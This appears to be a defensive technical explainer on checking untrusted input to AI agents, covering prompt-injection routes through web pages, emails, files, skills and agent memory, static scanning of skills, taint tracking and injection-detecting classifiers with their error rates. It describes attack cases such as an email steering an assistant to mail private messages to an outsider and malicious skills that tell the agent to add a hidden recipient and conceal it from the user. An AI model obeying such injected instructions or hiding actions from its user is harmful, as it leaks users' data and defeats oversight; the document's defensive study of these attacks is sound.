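# Checking untrusted inputs before an AI agent acts on them: static analysis, sandboxing and taint tracking

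## Where untrusted input enters an agent and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents, and so are assistants that manage a person's email and calendar. Much of what an agent reads was written by strangers (web pages, messages, files, third-party add-ons), and the agent acts with its user's permissions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places instructions in content the agent will read and the agent follows them instead of its user's instructions. Untrusted input is any content that someone other than the user or the operator could have written.

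Engineers have several ways to inspect or contain untrusted input before it does harm. Static analysis examines code or text without running it. Dynamic analysis runs a component, usually in a sandbox, and records what it does. A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Classifiers screen incoming text for signs of injection. Taint tracking marks untrusted data where it enters and carries the mark to everything derived from it. Which methods can help against an attack depends on where it enters and what the agent is doing at the time.

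### The agent loop

The usual design is a loop, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe in roughly these steps:

1. The application sends the model the conversation so far, together with a description of each available tool and its parameters.
2. The model produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run an external function with arguments the model chose.
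3. If the output is a tool call, the application decides whether to run it, and normally does.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and goes back to the first step.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer.

To send an email or delete a file, the model outputs text in a format that the application parses as a request. The application then either carries out the request or rejects it.

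In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails comes from an outsider and contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to the outsider's address. On the first pass through the loop, the model requests the emails, and the application fetches them and adds them to the conversation, which now contains requests from both the user and the outsider. On the next pass, the model should call the email tool with the summary and the manager's address. If the injection works, the model instead calls the tool with a private message and the outsider's address. The operator cannot solve this by removing the email tool, because the user's task needs it.

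### Instructions and data in one stream

Each message in the conversation carries a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the task, assistant for the model's output, and tool for the results of tool calls. Before every query, the application joins all the messages into a single string, which the model continues one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace the vulnerability to this arrangement. Separators mark where each message starts and ends, but the model processes everything as one sequence, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

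SQL injection is a similar problem that older software has largely solved. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form field, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the user's entry to the database strictly as a value, so that it can never become a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no place to apply such a fix, because inside the model there is only ever a next token to predict. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf, and doubts that anyone will ever remove the confusion completely.

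Training has nonetheless made models much harder to confuse. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios the company tested. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. An operator should expect less damage at rates this low, but any particular email could still succeed, and an attacker who can send many emails gets many attempts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, therefore treats the model as an untrusted component and calls for protections that hold whatever the model does.

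Forbidding the model from following any instruction that appears in data would block behaviour that users often want. Someone who asks an agent to complete today's entries in a to-do list wants it to follow the instructions in those entries, and a coding agent has to follow the documentation of the software it uses.

### Routes into the agent

Web pages are the widest and best-measured route for untrusted input to reach an agent. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. Site owners had placed about 4,000 to protect their content from AI systems and about 3,000 to identify bots, so many were not attacks on users. When the researchers gave such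 pages to 13 models to summarise, compliance with the injected instructions peaked at 8%, for smaller models given plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. The search relied on a list of known phrases, so it would have missed injections in unfamiliar wording.

Email attacks like the one in the example have also been used outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. A single message carried both a malicious attachment for the recipient and hidden text for the assistant that summarises the inbox. The hidden text could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

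Files can also carry injections. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which an instruction in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out through a network command that the agent's designers had exempted from human approval. Anything else a tool returns, such as a database record or a calendar entry, can carry an injection too. Wang and colleagues class all tool results as untrusted because the agent does not control the environment that produces them. Costa and colleagues distinguish between sources, since a search of a company database may return trusted but confidential data, while a search of the public web returns public, untrusted data.

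Tool descriptions and skills reach the agent before any task begins. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface, and its descriptions of those tools go into the prompt at the first step of the loop. Costa and colleagues assume that these descriptions are trustworthy, which is reasonable for tools the operator wrote but much less so for a stranger's server. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. A filter that looks for instructions inside data is little help in detecting malicious skills, because legitimate skills also consist of instructions.

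The last route is the agent's own memory, the files in which it keeps preferences and notes between sessions. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested Claude Code and Codex with four models. Instructions already planted in the memory files could steer the agents and persist into later sessions. In an initial exploration, they found that outside content rarely induced an agent to overwrite its own memory, but they did not study that step systematically. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's desktop app in which a document or website planted an instruction in memory, after which the app sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

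In program analysis, such a path runs from a source, where untrusted or secret data enters, to a sink, an operation that can do harm if that data reaches it. In the email example, the outsider's message is an untrusted source, the rest of the mailbox is a source of secrets, and the tool that sends mail is the sink. Other common sinks are running a command, writing a file and contacting a network address. Memory can be a sink when an agent writes to it and a source when a later session loads it.

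### Three moments for a check

An operator can intervene before a component is installed, before content reaches the model, or before a tool call takes effect.

| Moment | Material to examine | Techniques | In the email example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | Code, instructions and descriptions in a skill or MCP server | Static analysis; observed runs in a sandbox | Nothing to find: the email tool is honest and the hostile message has not arrived |
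| Before content reaches the model | The text a tool has fetched | Removal of hidden content; classifiers; keeping the text from the part of the agent that plans | The body of the outsider's email |
| Before a tool call takes effect | The tool, its arguments and the origin of the data behind them | Policy checks on tainted data; tests of whether untrusted text influenced the call; confinement of code | The recipient's address |

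Checks before installation can take more time because the package isn't changing and no user is waiting for an answer. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of the open-source agent OpenClaw, proposes parsing a skill's code into a syntax tree and tracing how data moves through it to find, for example, code that collects passwords or opens unexpected network connections.

The second opportunity to check input comes between the third and fourth steps of the loop, when the application holds a result that the model has not yet received. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends converting documents to minimal plain text and stripping out scripts and macros. This removes many hidden instructions but not those written in plain, visible English, and stripping too much can discard text the task needs. A classifier has to catch the remaining instructions by recognising their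 wording. A more drastic option is to give a placeholder instead of the text to the planner, the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next.

The wording of untrusted input matters less once the model has requested a tool call. A rule that mail may go only to addresses the user supplied would stop the private message to the outsider, however persuasive the email was. For subtler rules, the application needs labels that record how far each piece of data is trusted and who may read it. Taint tracking attaches these labels when content enters and checks them at the tool call. Other defences compare the call with the user's purpose. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) describes one, ClawGuard, that works out the permitted access from the user's request before the agent reads any tool output, then enforces it at every call. Confinement applies last, limiting which files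 and network addresses a command can reach while it runs. Many products also ask the user to approve risky calls, though Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such prompts and click through them.

David C and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* both emphasize this last moment most, because a fixed rule about actions does not depend on a model's judgement. But the rule can still miss some attacks. An email could instruct the model to leave out bad news or write an empty summary. The assistant would then send a worthless summary to the right manager through a permitted call, and a check on the recipient would not catch this.

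Researchers also sort defences in other ways. *DefenseComposer* (2026) places 13 defences at model input, tool use and returned content. It has no installation stage because it covers only defences that operate while the agent runs. Wang and colleagues add a level for changes to the model itself.

### Measuring a defence

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Evaluating a defence requires both figures, because an agent that refused every tool call would have an attack success rate of zero. Much of the lost utility comes from false positives, where a check blocks or flags something harmless. For example, a rule that forbids sending any mail after the agent has read an outsider's message would stop the summary from reaching the manager even when there is no attack.

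An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts and the setting. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, was tested in a graphical interface without safeguards, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. Newer models do better, but any single figure is still suspect because the risk accumulates over repeated attempts.

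The choice of attack matters even more. A static test replays a fixed list of old attacks, while an adaptive attack adjusts to the defence it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried both on two defences, one that marks off parts of the prompt with special delimiters and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search tuned to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. The study covered 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

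The 1% and 95% figures both come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used for many of the results in this field. It has four simulated environments: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Across them, the agent has 74 tools and 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Separate injection tasks specify the attacker's goal, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment and puts the injected text where a third party could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. The first version had 27 injection tasks and 629 pairs. The version Costa and colleagues used has 36 injection tasks.

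Ordinary code then inspects the state of the environment to check separately whether the user's task and the attacker's task succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge too. They report utility without attacks, utility under attack, and attack success rate. In 2024 the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attacker present, and attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in under 25% of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack, since weaker ones tended to fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

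The benchmark is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it. When Costa and colleagues checked by hand the attacks it had automatically scored as successful, they found some in which a policy had blocked the attacker's tool call. Wang, Li and colleagues make a more serious criticism. They argue that existing benchmarks consist mainly of tasks the user's prompt specifies in full, which makes defences that keep tool results away from the model look better than they are. Costa and colleagues' sorting of the 97 tasks gives this some support, because the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the tools return in only about 20 of them, most of which are in the banking and Slack environments. A defence that hides all tool results from the model can therefore do well on the other tasks and still fail a user whose agent has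 to act on what it finds.

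## Static analysis of skills and tools before installation

A skill is a folder of text and code that anyone can read in full before an agent loads it. But registries list far more skills than people could review by hand, so software does most of the reading. In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries that did not vet what they listed (*Do Not Mention This to the User*, 2026). A skill runs on the user's own machine with the user's privileges, so an attacker who persuades someone to install one needs no further exploit. In February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that it had found hundreds of malicious skills for the agent OpenClaw within a few days, including backdoors and password stealers.

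Scanners use some mix of five techniques, which a small, harmless skill can illustrate. Suppose a skill called city-weather has two files. The first, SKILL.md, contains a description, a declaration that the skill needs network access, and an instruction to run a script with the city's name whenever the user asks about the weather. The script, forecast.py, reads the user's key for a weather service from an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to programs). It encodes the key in Base64 (a way of writing data as ordinary characters), as one common login method requires. It then sends the encoded key and the city's name to the service and prints the forecast.

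### Pattern rules

The technique that takes the least computation is a list of regular expressions, which are templates for matching text. Liu and colleagues defined 14 patterns. One matches code that reads an environment variable with a word such as "key" or "password" in its name. Others match requests to an outside address, commands that download a script and immediately run it, and encoded text that the program decodes and executes. The weather script matches the first two, so a scanner with these rules would report it for harvesting credentials and transmitting data, although it does only what any client of a paid web service must do.

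NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* is a larger scanner of this kind. According to *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026), it checks for 71 patterns in categories such as prompt injection and privilege escalation, then gives a risk score and recommends whether to install the skill.

Regular expressions match text regardless of its role in the program. Liu and colleagues reviewed the false alarms of a scanner published by Cisco and found that it had flagged a line that merely imports a networking library as attempted data theft. It had also flagged example commands in documentation and dummy keys in test files for exposing passwords. It classified a routine command that clears a software cache as destructive.

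### Syntax trees and data flow

A parser avoids some of these mistakes by converting the script into a syntax tree, where each node represents one construct, such as an assignment, a function call or a piece of quoted text. In the tree for forecast.py, the request to the weather service is a call node, with the address and the login header beneath it. An import statement is a different kind of node, so a rule about calls does not match it. The tree also distinguishes functions with similar names. Cisco's scanner had flagged Python's `re.compile`, which prepares a search pattern, as possible code injection because its name ends in the same word as `compile`, which compiles code.

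With the tree in hand, an analyser can follow data through the program. On the weather script it would proceed as follows:

1. Reading the key from the environment is a source, so the analyser marks the variable that receives the key.
2. The script passes that variable to the Base64 function, and the analyser marks the result too.
3. The script puts the encoded key into the login header, which now carries the mark.
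4. The header goes into a network request, which is a sink, and the analyser reports the whole path.

The report is correct, because the key does leave the machine. It is also more useful than two separate pattern matches, since a reviewer can see where the key goes and recognise the address of the weather service. But the analysis cannot determine that the user is happy for the key to go there. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives this step the most weight of the five in its scanner. The reason it gives is that a complete chain from a credential through an encoding step to the network is rare in harmless code, but the weather skill contains one.

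So far, there is little evidence that data-flow analysis adds much to pattern rules. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes SkillFortify, a scanner with a rule for code that both encodes data and contacts an outside address. The rule fired 44 times on 270 malicious test skills, and each time pattern matching had already caught the skill. This is a weak test of data-flow analysis, though, because the rule checks only that the two operations occur together, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that the test set had no attack spread out enough to evade the individual patterns.

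### Unsafe arguments in honest tools

Data-flow analysis can also find mistakes in tools whose authors meant no harm. For example, forecast.py might fetch the weather by running a command-line program, with a command made by joining fixed text to the name of a city. The model writes the city's name, so if it has just read a web page containing an injection, a stranger may in effect have chosen that name. A shell (the program that interprets typed commands) treats certain characters as the end of one command and the start of another, so a city name containing them could make the tool run anything the user could run.

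In a taint-style vulnerability, data from an untrusted source reaches a dangerous operation, called a sink, without an adequate check. For example, a tool that pastes an unchecked argument into a database query allows SQL injection, with the input coming from the model instead of a web form.

To find such flaws, the analyser treats every parameter of a tool as a source, and shell commands, database queries and file operations as sinks. It also needs a list of sanitisers, the operations that make data safe for a particular sink. For example, the analyser would remove the mark after a test that the city's name contains only letters and spaces. Any path by which marked data still reaches a sink is a probable vulnerability.

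A static analyser can miss untrusted input in an agent's code for two reasons. First, a programmer may assume that arguments are safe because they come from the application's own model and not from a stranger, and an analyser set up on the same assumption would not flag them. Second, an MCP server typically registers its functions with a library, which calls them when a request arrives. Unless the analyser has a rule for that library, it may not recognise the functions' parameters as sources of untrusted input.

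The flaw is often easy to fix. The author can pass the city to the weather program as a separate value without involving a shell, or use a parameterised query for a database, so that whatever the model writes is treated as data and not run as code. This doesn't work for a tool built to run commands. The analyser will correctly report a path from the argument to the shell, and the operator has to limit what the commands can do instead.

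### Declared and inferred permissions

A fourth technique compares the access a skill requests with the access its contents seem to need. SkillFortify sorts resources into eight types, including files, the network, environment variables and the shell, and gives each an access level of none, read, write or admin. It infers these levels from the package's contents. A web address implies at least read access to the network, an environment variable reference implies read access to the environment, and a shell command implies write access to the shell.

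The inferred permissions for city-weather are network read and environment read. The skill declared only network read, so SkillFortify would report a violation, which the skill's author could fix by adding a line to SKILL.md.

Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes the analysis never uses more access than it declares. For each resource *r*, *D(r)* is the declared level of access, *I(r)* is the inferred level, and *A(r)* is the highest level the skill uses when it runs. The inference rules may overestimate access but never underestimate it, so *A(r) ≤ I(r)*. A skill passes only if *I(r) ≤ D(r)* for every resource, which gives *A(r) ≤ D(r)*.

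The first inequality holds only for operations that the analyser extracts from the package. If a script assembles a command from fragments at run time, or reads an address from another file, the proof does not cover that operation. The guarantee also covers only which permissions a package uses, not what it uses them for. If city-weather had declared full access to the environment and the network, it could have sent the key to anyone and still passed, because the levels do not record which key is read or which address it is sent to.

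In Bhardwaj's own tests, SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and raised no alarm on 270 benign ones. The skills were generated examples, and Bhardwaj warns that real ones, which routinely contact the network and start other programs, would be a harder test for false alarms. The scanner missed all eight cases in which a public skill took the name of a company's private one, and four of the eight in which a name closely imitated a well-known skill. Recognising those attacks requires a list of other skills' names, which no single package contains.

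Missing declarations are a bigger practical obstacle. OpenClaw's marketplace does not require them, and Chen and colleagues give this comparison the lowest weight in their scanner because skill developers declare permissions inconsistently. A looser version compares a skill's behaviour with its description. Of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 115 had a capability that a reader could not have guessed from the documentation. One of the 157 was presented as a calculator but gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

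### Reviewing the written instructions

Scanners designed for ordinary software concentrate on code, but most of the harmful material in malicious skills is in SKILL.md, the file that instructs the agent. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 harmful features in the 157 malicious skills and found 84.2% of the features in SKILL.md files and 8.5% in scripts. Because an agent acts on what SKILL.md tells it to do, a command or request written there can do as much damage as a line of code.

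Regular expressions are poorly suited to catching harmful instructions, which can be phrased in many ways. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each SKILL.md to GPT-5.2 and asked whether it contained instructions that were meant to override the user's, were hidden in comments or invisible characters, or pushed the agent towards unsafe actions such as never asking for permission. A model reviewing city-weather could also recognise that a weather skill has an obvious reason to send a key to a weather service, which the earlier techniques could not.

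A model that reviews a skill may be reading text written by an attacker, who can address instructions to it or describe the harmful step as a routine part of the job. Human reviewers can miss comments and invisible characters, which do not appear when a browser displays the file but remain in the raw text that the agent reads. VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills for a report in October 2026, and its follow-up post, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), discusses this kind of concealment.

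### Detection rates

SkillsMetric gives the most detailed account of which attacks a scanner can detect. It scores each skill out of 100 in five stages, which examine: suspicious patterns, unusual text statistics (encoded data has a different distribution of characters from prose), data flow, odd combinations of imported libraries, and mismatches between the skill's description and its behaviour. The score is a weighted sum, with 30% of the weight on data flow, plus a small bonus when several stages flag the same skill. A skill that scores 25 or more counts as suspicious.

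Chen and colleagues tested the scanner on 2,000 real skills they assumed were benign and 266 malicious ones they made, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills. The scanner caught 62.4% of the malicious skills. They reported that 63.4% of the skills it flagged were malicious (its precision), which implies about 96 false alarms among the 2,000.

The scanner's detection rate varied widely by type of attack. It caught 93% of the skills that stole data over the network and 93% of those that hid a payload inside other data, but 28% of those that downloaded a script and ran it. Of the 12 that relied on prompt injection, it caught only the 5 that included blocks of code. It caught none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files, because they used the same standard functions as any clean-up script, without encoding, unusual libraries or network traffic. Rates based on 11 or 12 samples are rough,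 but the reason the scanner missed file destruction would apply to larger samples too.

In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared several scanners on the same packages. Their benchmark has 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a benign one. They built 81 of the malicious skills by adding attacks to popular skills and took the other ten from OpenClaw's marketplace. Two of the scanners, MalBench and SkillScan, come from earlier research on skills, and the comparison includes MalBench both with and without a language model.

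| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 91) | Benign skills flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, rules only | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench, rules and a language model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan, rules and a language model | 50 | 4 |
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| AgentTrap's own language-model reviewer | 80 | 2 |

Adding a language model to MalBench's rules raised detection and reduced false alarms. The quality of the review also matters, since the best outside scanner missed 41 of the 91 malicious skills, while AgentTrap's reviewer missed 11 with a fairly small model, GPT-5.4-mini. That result probably overstates how well the reviewer detects attacks, because Zhuang and colleagues wrote its prompt from their own knowledge of attacks on skills and also constructed most of the attacks.

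VirusTotal's result of zero also needs careful interpretation. Antivirus engines rely heavily on fingerprints of known malicious files and on known malicious addresses. Zhuang and colleagues had replaced real destinations with inert ones to make the benchmark safe to run, which removed much of what such an engine could have recognised. The result is good evidence that signatures do not catch newly written attacks, but weaker evidence about how well they catch campaigns already in circulation, of which VirusTotal had found hundreds of examples in February.

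### Rare malice and false alarms

A scanner that performs well on a benchmark may still be wrong about most of the skills it flags in a registry, because malicious skills are so much rarer there. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, static analysis flagged 4,287 of the 98,380 skills. They then ran the candidates in a sandbox and reviewed by hand those that did anything suspicious, and confirmed 157 as malicious. On those counts the precision of the static stage was

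157 ÷ 4,287 = 3.7%,

or about one confirmed case for every 27 flags. Only 0.16% of the whole collection was confirmed malicious, roughly one skill in 630.

When malicious skills are rare, most of a scanner's warnings can be false alarms. In AgentTrap, SkillScan flagged 55% of the malicious skills and 8% of the benign ones. If it had the same rates on the 98,380 skills, and exactly 157 were malicious, it would catch about 86 of them and raise about 7,860 false alarms, for a precision of 1.1%. Malicious skills were much more common in OpenClaw's marketplace during an attack campaign in early 2026. Bhardwaj recounts that the company Koi Security counted 341 among 2,857 skills there. At the same rates, the scanner would catch about 187 of them and raise about 201 false alarms, so nearly half its warnings would be right. The 8% rate is probably too high for ordinary skills, since Zhuang and colleagues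 chose benign tasks that need powerful permissions. But even a rate of 1% would produce about 980 false alarms in the larger collection.

Large-scale scans of real skills are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues estimate that Cisco's scanner had a precision of at most 1.1% on their collection, even assuming that it caught all 157 malicious skills. SkillsMetric flagged 1.75% of 138,133 skills, and when Chen and colleagues inspected the highest scorers, they found mostly legitimate security tools, such as programs for testing a company's defences, which have to contain code that scanners flag as dangerous. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that 13.4% of the skills it examined had at least one critical security issue. That figure includes skills by careless authors as well as hostile ones, so it is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious.

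The 3.7% figure may well be too low. Liu and colleagues ran each skill for at most 60 seconds, and when they reviewed a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates, they judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers, code that waits for a particular date, machine or later session. If all of these were malicious, the precision of the static stage would be around 95%. The estimated precision could therefore be almost anything, depending on how one counts code that never ran. Ordinary software also contains code that runs only under certain conditions, which is a reason to doubt the high figure, but it would still be a mistake to call all the unconfirmed candidates false alarms.

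The survey could also have missed malicious skills among the 94,093 that matched no pattern, since nobody ran them to look for hidden behaviour, except for a small sample used as benign examples. MalBench's rules and language model, which come from the same line of research, missed about half of AgentTrap's malicious skills.

### Limits of static analysis

A perfect scanner is impossible. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, if a scanner could always tell whether a skill will send the user's key to a stranger, it could also be used to determine whether any program without network access eventually finishes. One would build a skill that runs the program and then sends the key to a stranger, so that the key is sent only if the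 program finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for all programs whether they finish.

A scanner must therefore miss some attacks, raise some false alarms, or sometimes decline to answer. Under the theorem, a scanner can still be right about most real programs. A registry can also reject any skill that its scanner cannot analyse, or accept only skills written in a language restricted enough for a scanner to work out what they do. Most of the failures described above have more ordinary causes. The file-destroying skills that SkillsMetric missed, for example, contained nothing difficult to analyse.

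Static analysis can also miss harmful code that is not in the package. Downloading a script and running it was the most common technique among the confirmed malicious skills, accounting for 159 of the 632 labelled features. A scanner can report the download, but legitimate installers also download and run scripts, and the skill's author can change the script on the server after the skill has passed the scan.

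Plain-language instructions raise a separate problem, because the same sentence can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Liu and colleagues describe an email skill that told the agent to add an attacker's address as a hidden recipient and not to mention this to the user. The demand for secrecy shows that the instruction is malicious. Without it, the instruction could have come from a company that keeps copies of its correspondence for legal reasons. Whether it is theft depends on who owns the address, which a scanner that examines only the package cannot determine, even with unlimited computing power.

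Another skill in the survey was a copy of a legitimate presentation-making skill, 98.3% identical to the original. The three added lines instructed the agent to run a backup script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker. Many people want their files backed up, so neither a language model nor a human could tell that those lines were malicious without knowing where the copies went. A reviewer who had the original skill could have easily spotted the addition by comparing the two.

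Skills also affect different models differently. Bhardwaj excludes the model's interpretation of instructions from SkillFortify's guarantee because two versions of a model may interpret the same sentence differently.

### The case for scanning anyway

Defenders of scanning can accept all this and reply that it takes very little time. SkillsMetric processes 142 skills a second, so its pass over 138,133 skills would take about 16 minutes. SkillFortify checked its 540 test skills in 0.3 seconds. At those speeds a scanner is worth running even if it catches only careless attackers, and many attackers are careless. One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. All 85 impersonated well-known brands and shared 26 identical lines of text. A registry that compared new submissions with known malicious skills could therefore have removed more than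 half of the confirmed cases with very little effort. When Liu and colleagues reported the 157 skills, the registries took all of them down.

Automatically blocking everything that triggers a warning would remove many legitimate tools, especially security tools. Chen and colleagues suggest blocking only the highest-scoring skills and sending the uncertain cases, around 2% of skills, to a language model. They estimate that this makes review about 50 times cheaper than having the model read every skill.

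The drawback of this saving is that low-scoring skills never reach the language model. In the reported results, these include the file-destroying skills and most of the prompt injections, which a model might have recognised. At the reported rate of one skill a second, a single language model reviewer could read all 138,133 skills in about 38 hours. Reading everything may well be practical for a registry, which has to examine each version only once. A scanner's score could then determine which skills also receive a slower check, such as an observed run in a sandbox.

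A clean scan result is a weaker signal than a flag, and users may easily mistake it for approval. In *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, Zahn reports on a campaign that has distributed altered copies of popular skills since July. One copy passed three security scans and was still available in the skills.sh registry when the article appeared.

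## Classifiers that screen incoming text for injected instructions

An agent with no malicious skills installed can still read an email that contains injected instructions. Such text arrives while the agent is working, so any check has to be quick and automatic. The usual check is a detector, a classifier that examines each tool result before the application adds it to the conversation. Detectors are popular largely because an operator can add one without changing the agent or its model.

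### From text to a score

Suppose the assistant from the earlier example fetches the outsider's email. A typical detector would handle it like this:

1. The application passes the text of the email to the detector.
2. If the text is too long for the detector to read at once (the limit is often 512 tokens), the detector splits it into windows.
3. A model gives each window a score between 0 and 1, and the highest score becomes the score for the whole email.
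4. The application compares this score with a threshold, usually 0.5.
5. If the score is above the threshold, the application drops the email or stops to ask the user. Otherwise the email goes to the agent.

The model in the third step is usually a small language model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples labelled as harmless or as injections. Examples include Meta's Prompt Guard, a detector from the security company Protect AI, and PIGuard, from academic researchers. These models are far smaller than the ones that run agents, and they process a short text in about a hundredth of a second.

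A probe is a simpler classifier that uses the internal activations of a larger model. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, describe one built on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model trained to follow instructions. As the model processes a text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers. PIShield takes the list *h* for the last token at the 14th layer, which can carry information about everything that came before, and calculates

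score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The weights *w* and *b* come from training on 20,000 texts, half of which contain an instruction. The researchers tried every layer and kept the one that classified held-out examples best. They reasoned that a model trained to follow instructions must represent internally whether a text contains one. In support of this, they found no layer that worked well in a version of Llama without that training.

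Developers can also ask a general-purpose model whether a text contains an injection, but this is much slower than using a dedicated classifier. In *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 took an average of 3.9 seconds per text and Prompt Guard 2 took about 0.04 seconds.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold blocks less legitimate text but misses more attacks. Liu (2026) measured this trade-off in *Passing the Test You Trained On* by replaying the correct tool calls for the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated offices and banks, and collecting 585 harmless tool results and 432 containing injections. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught about 74% of the injections but flagged 20% of the harmless results. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of the harmless results, it caught nine of the 432 injections (2.1%).

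The threshold has to rise so far because some harmless results get extremely high scores. For example, PIGuard gives a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's short confirmation that it has changed the user's password. Formatting causes some of the false positives. When Liu removed the field names that AgentDojo puts around each value, PIGuard's false positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20% to 6.7% with almost no change in detection. But at a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard still caught only 3% of the injections.

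False positives accumulate over a task. On a separate set of results with no attacks anywhere, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the results but would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, because a task involves three or four results on average and one false alarm is enough to stop it. The same thing happens within long documents. If a detector wrongly flags each window with probability *p*, it flags a harmless document of *N* windows with probability

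1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, for which a 1% error rate per window becomes 98% for the document. Keeping the document's rate at 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 40,000 per window. Both figures assume that errors in different windows are independent. Overlapping windows tend to be wrong together, so the document's true error rate would be lower than 98%.

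Developers often choose a threshold using a small sample. *PVDetector* (2026), for example, set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged at most one of 100 harmless queries. With a sample that small, one or two queries determine the threshold, so the actual false positive rate could easily be 2% or 3%.

For some detectors, no threshold is satisfactory. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and tried thresholds across the whole range. No detector achieved both an F1 score (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct) of at least 0.95 on ordinary test data and a false positive rate of at most 10% on a set of harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. The best detector had a false positive rate of 22.6% on the harmless prompts when it met the F1 target. It also confidently misclassified 32%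 of a larger set of difficult harmless prompts, giving them scores of at least 0.9. Additional training on 419 harmless examples nearly eliminated false positives on prompts the researchers had written in a similar style, but only reduced the rate on prompts from public collections from 31.4% to 31.0%. The false positive rate would probably be lower for an assistant that reads ordinary email, since Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts.

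As with the skill scanners, a detector's flags are less likely to be correct when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculate that 89% of their best detector's flags would be correct if one text in ten were an attack, but only 7% would be if one in a thousand were.

An operator could instead block high-scoring texts, allow low-scoring ones, and send the uncertain ones to a slower reviewer. Lan and colleagues tested this with three small models and GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each small model had to pass on more than 91% of all texts, so using it first saves little work. The combined systems also blocked 41% to 46% of harmless texts. The researchers had tuned the reviewer to miss as few attacks as possible, and a more lenient one would block fewer harmless texts but miss more attacks.

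### Why detectors do well on some benchmarks and badly on others

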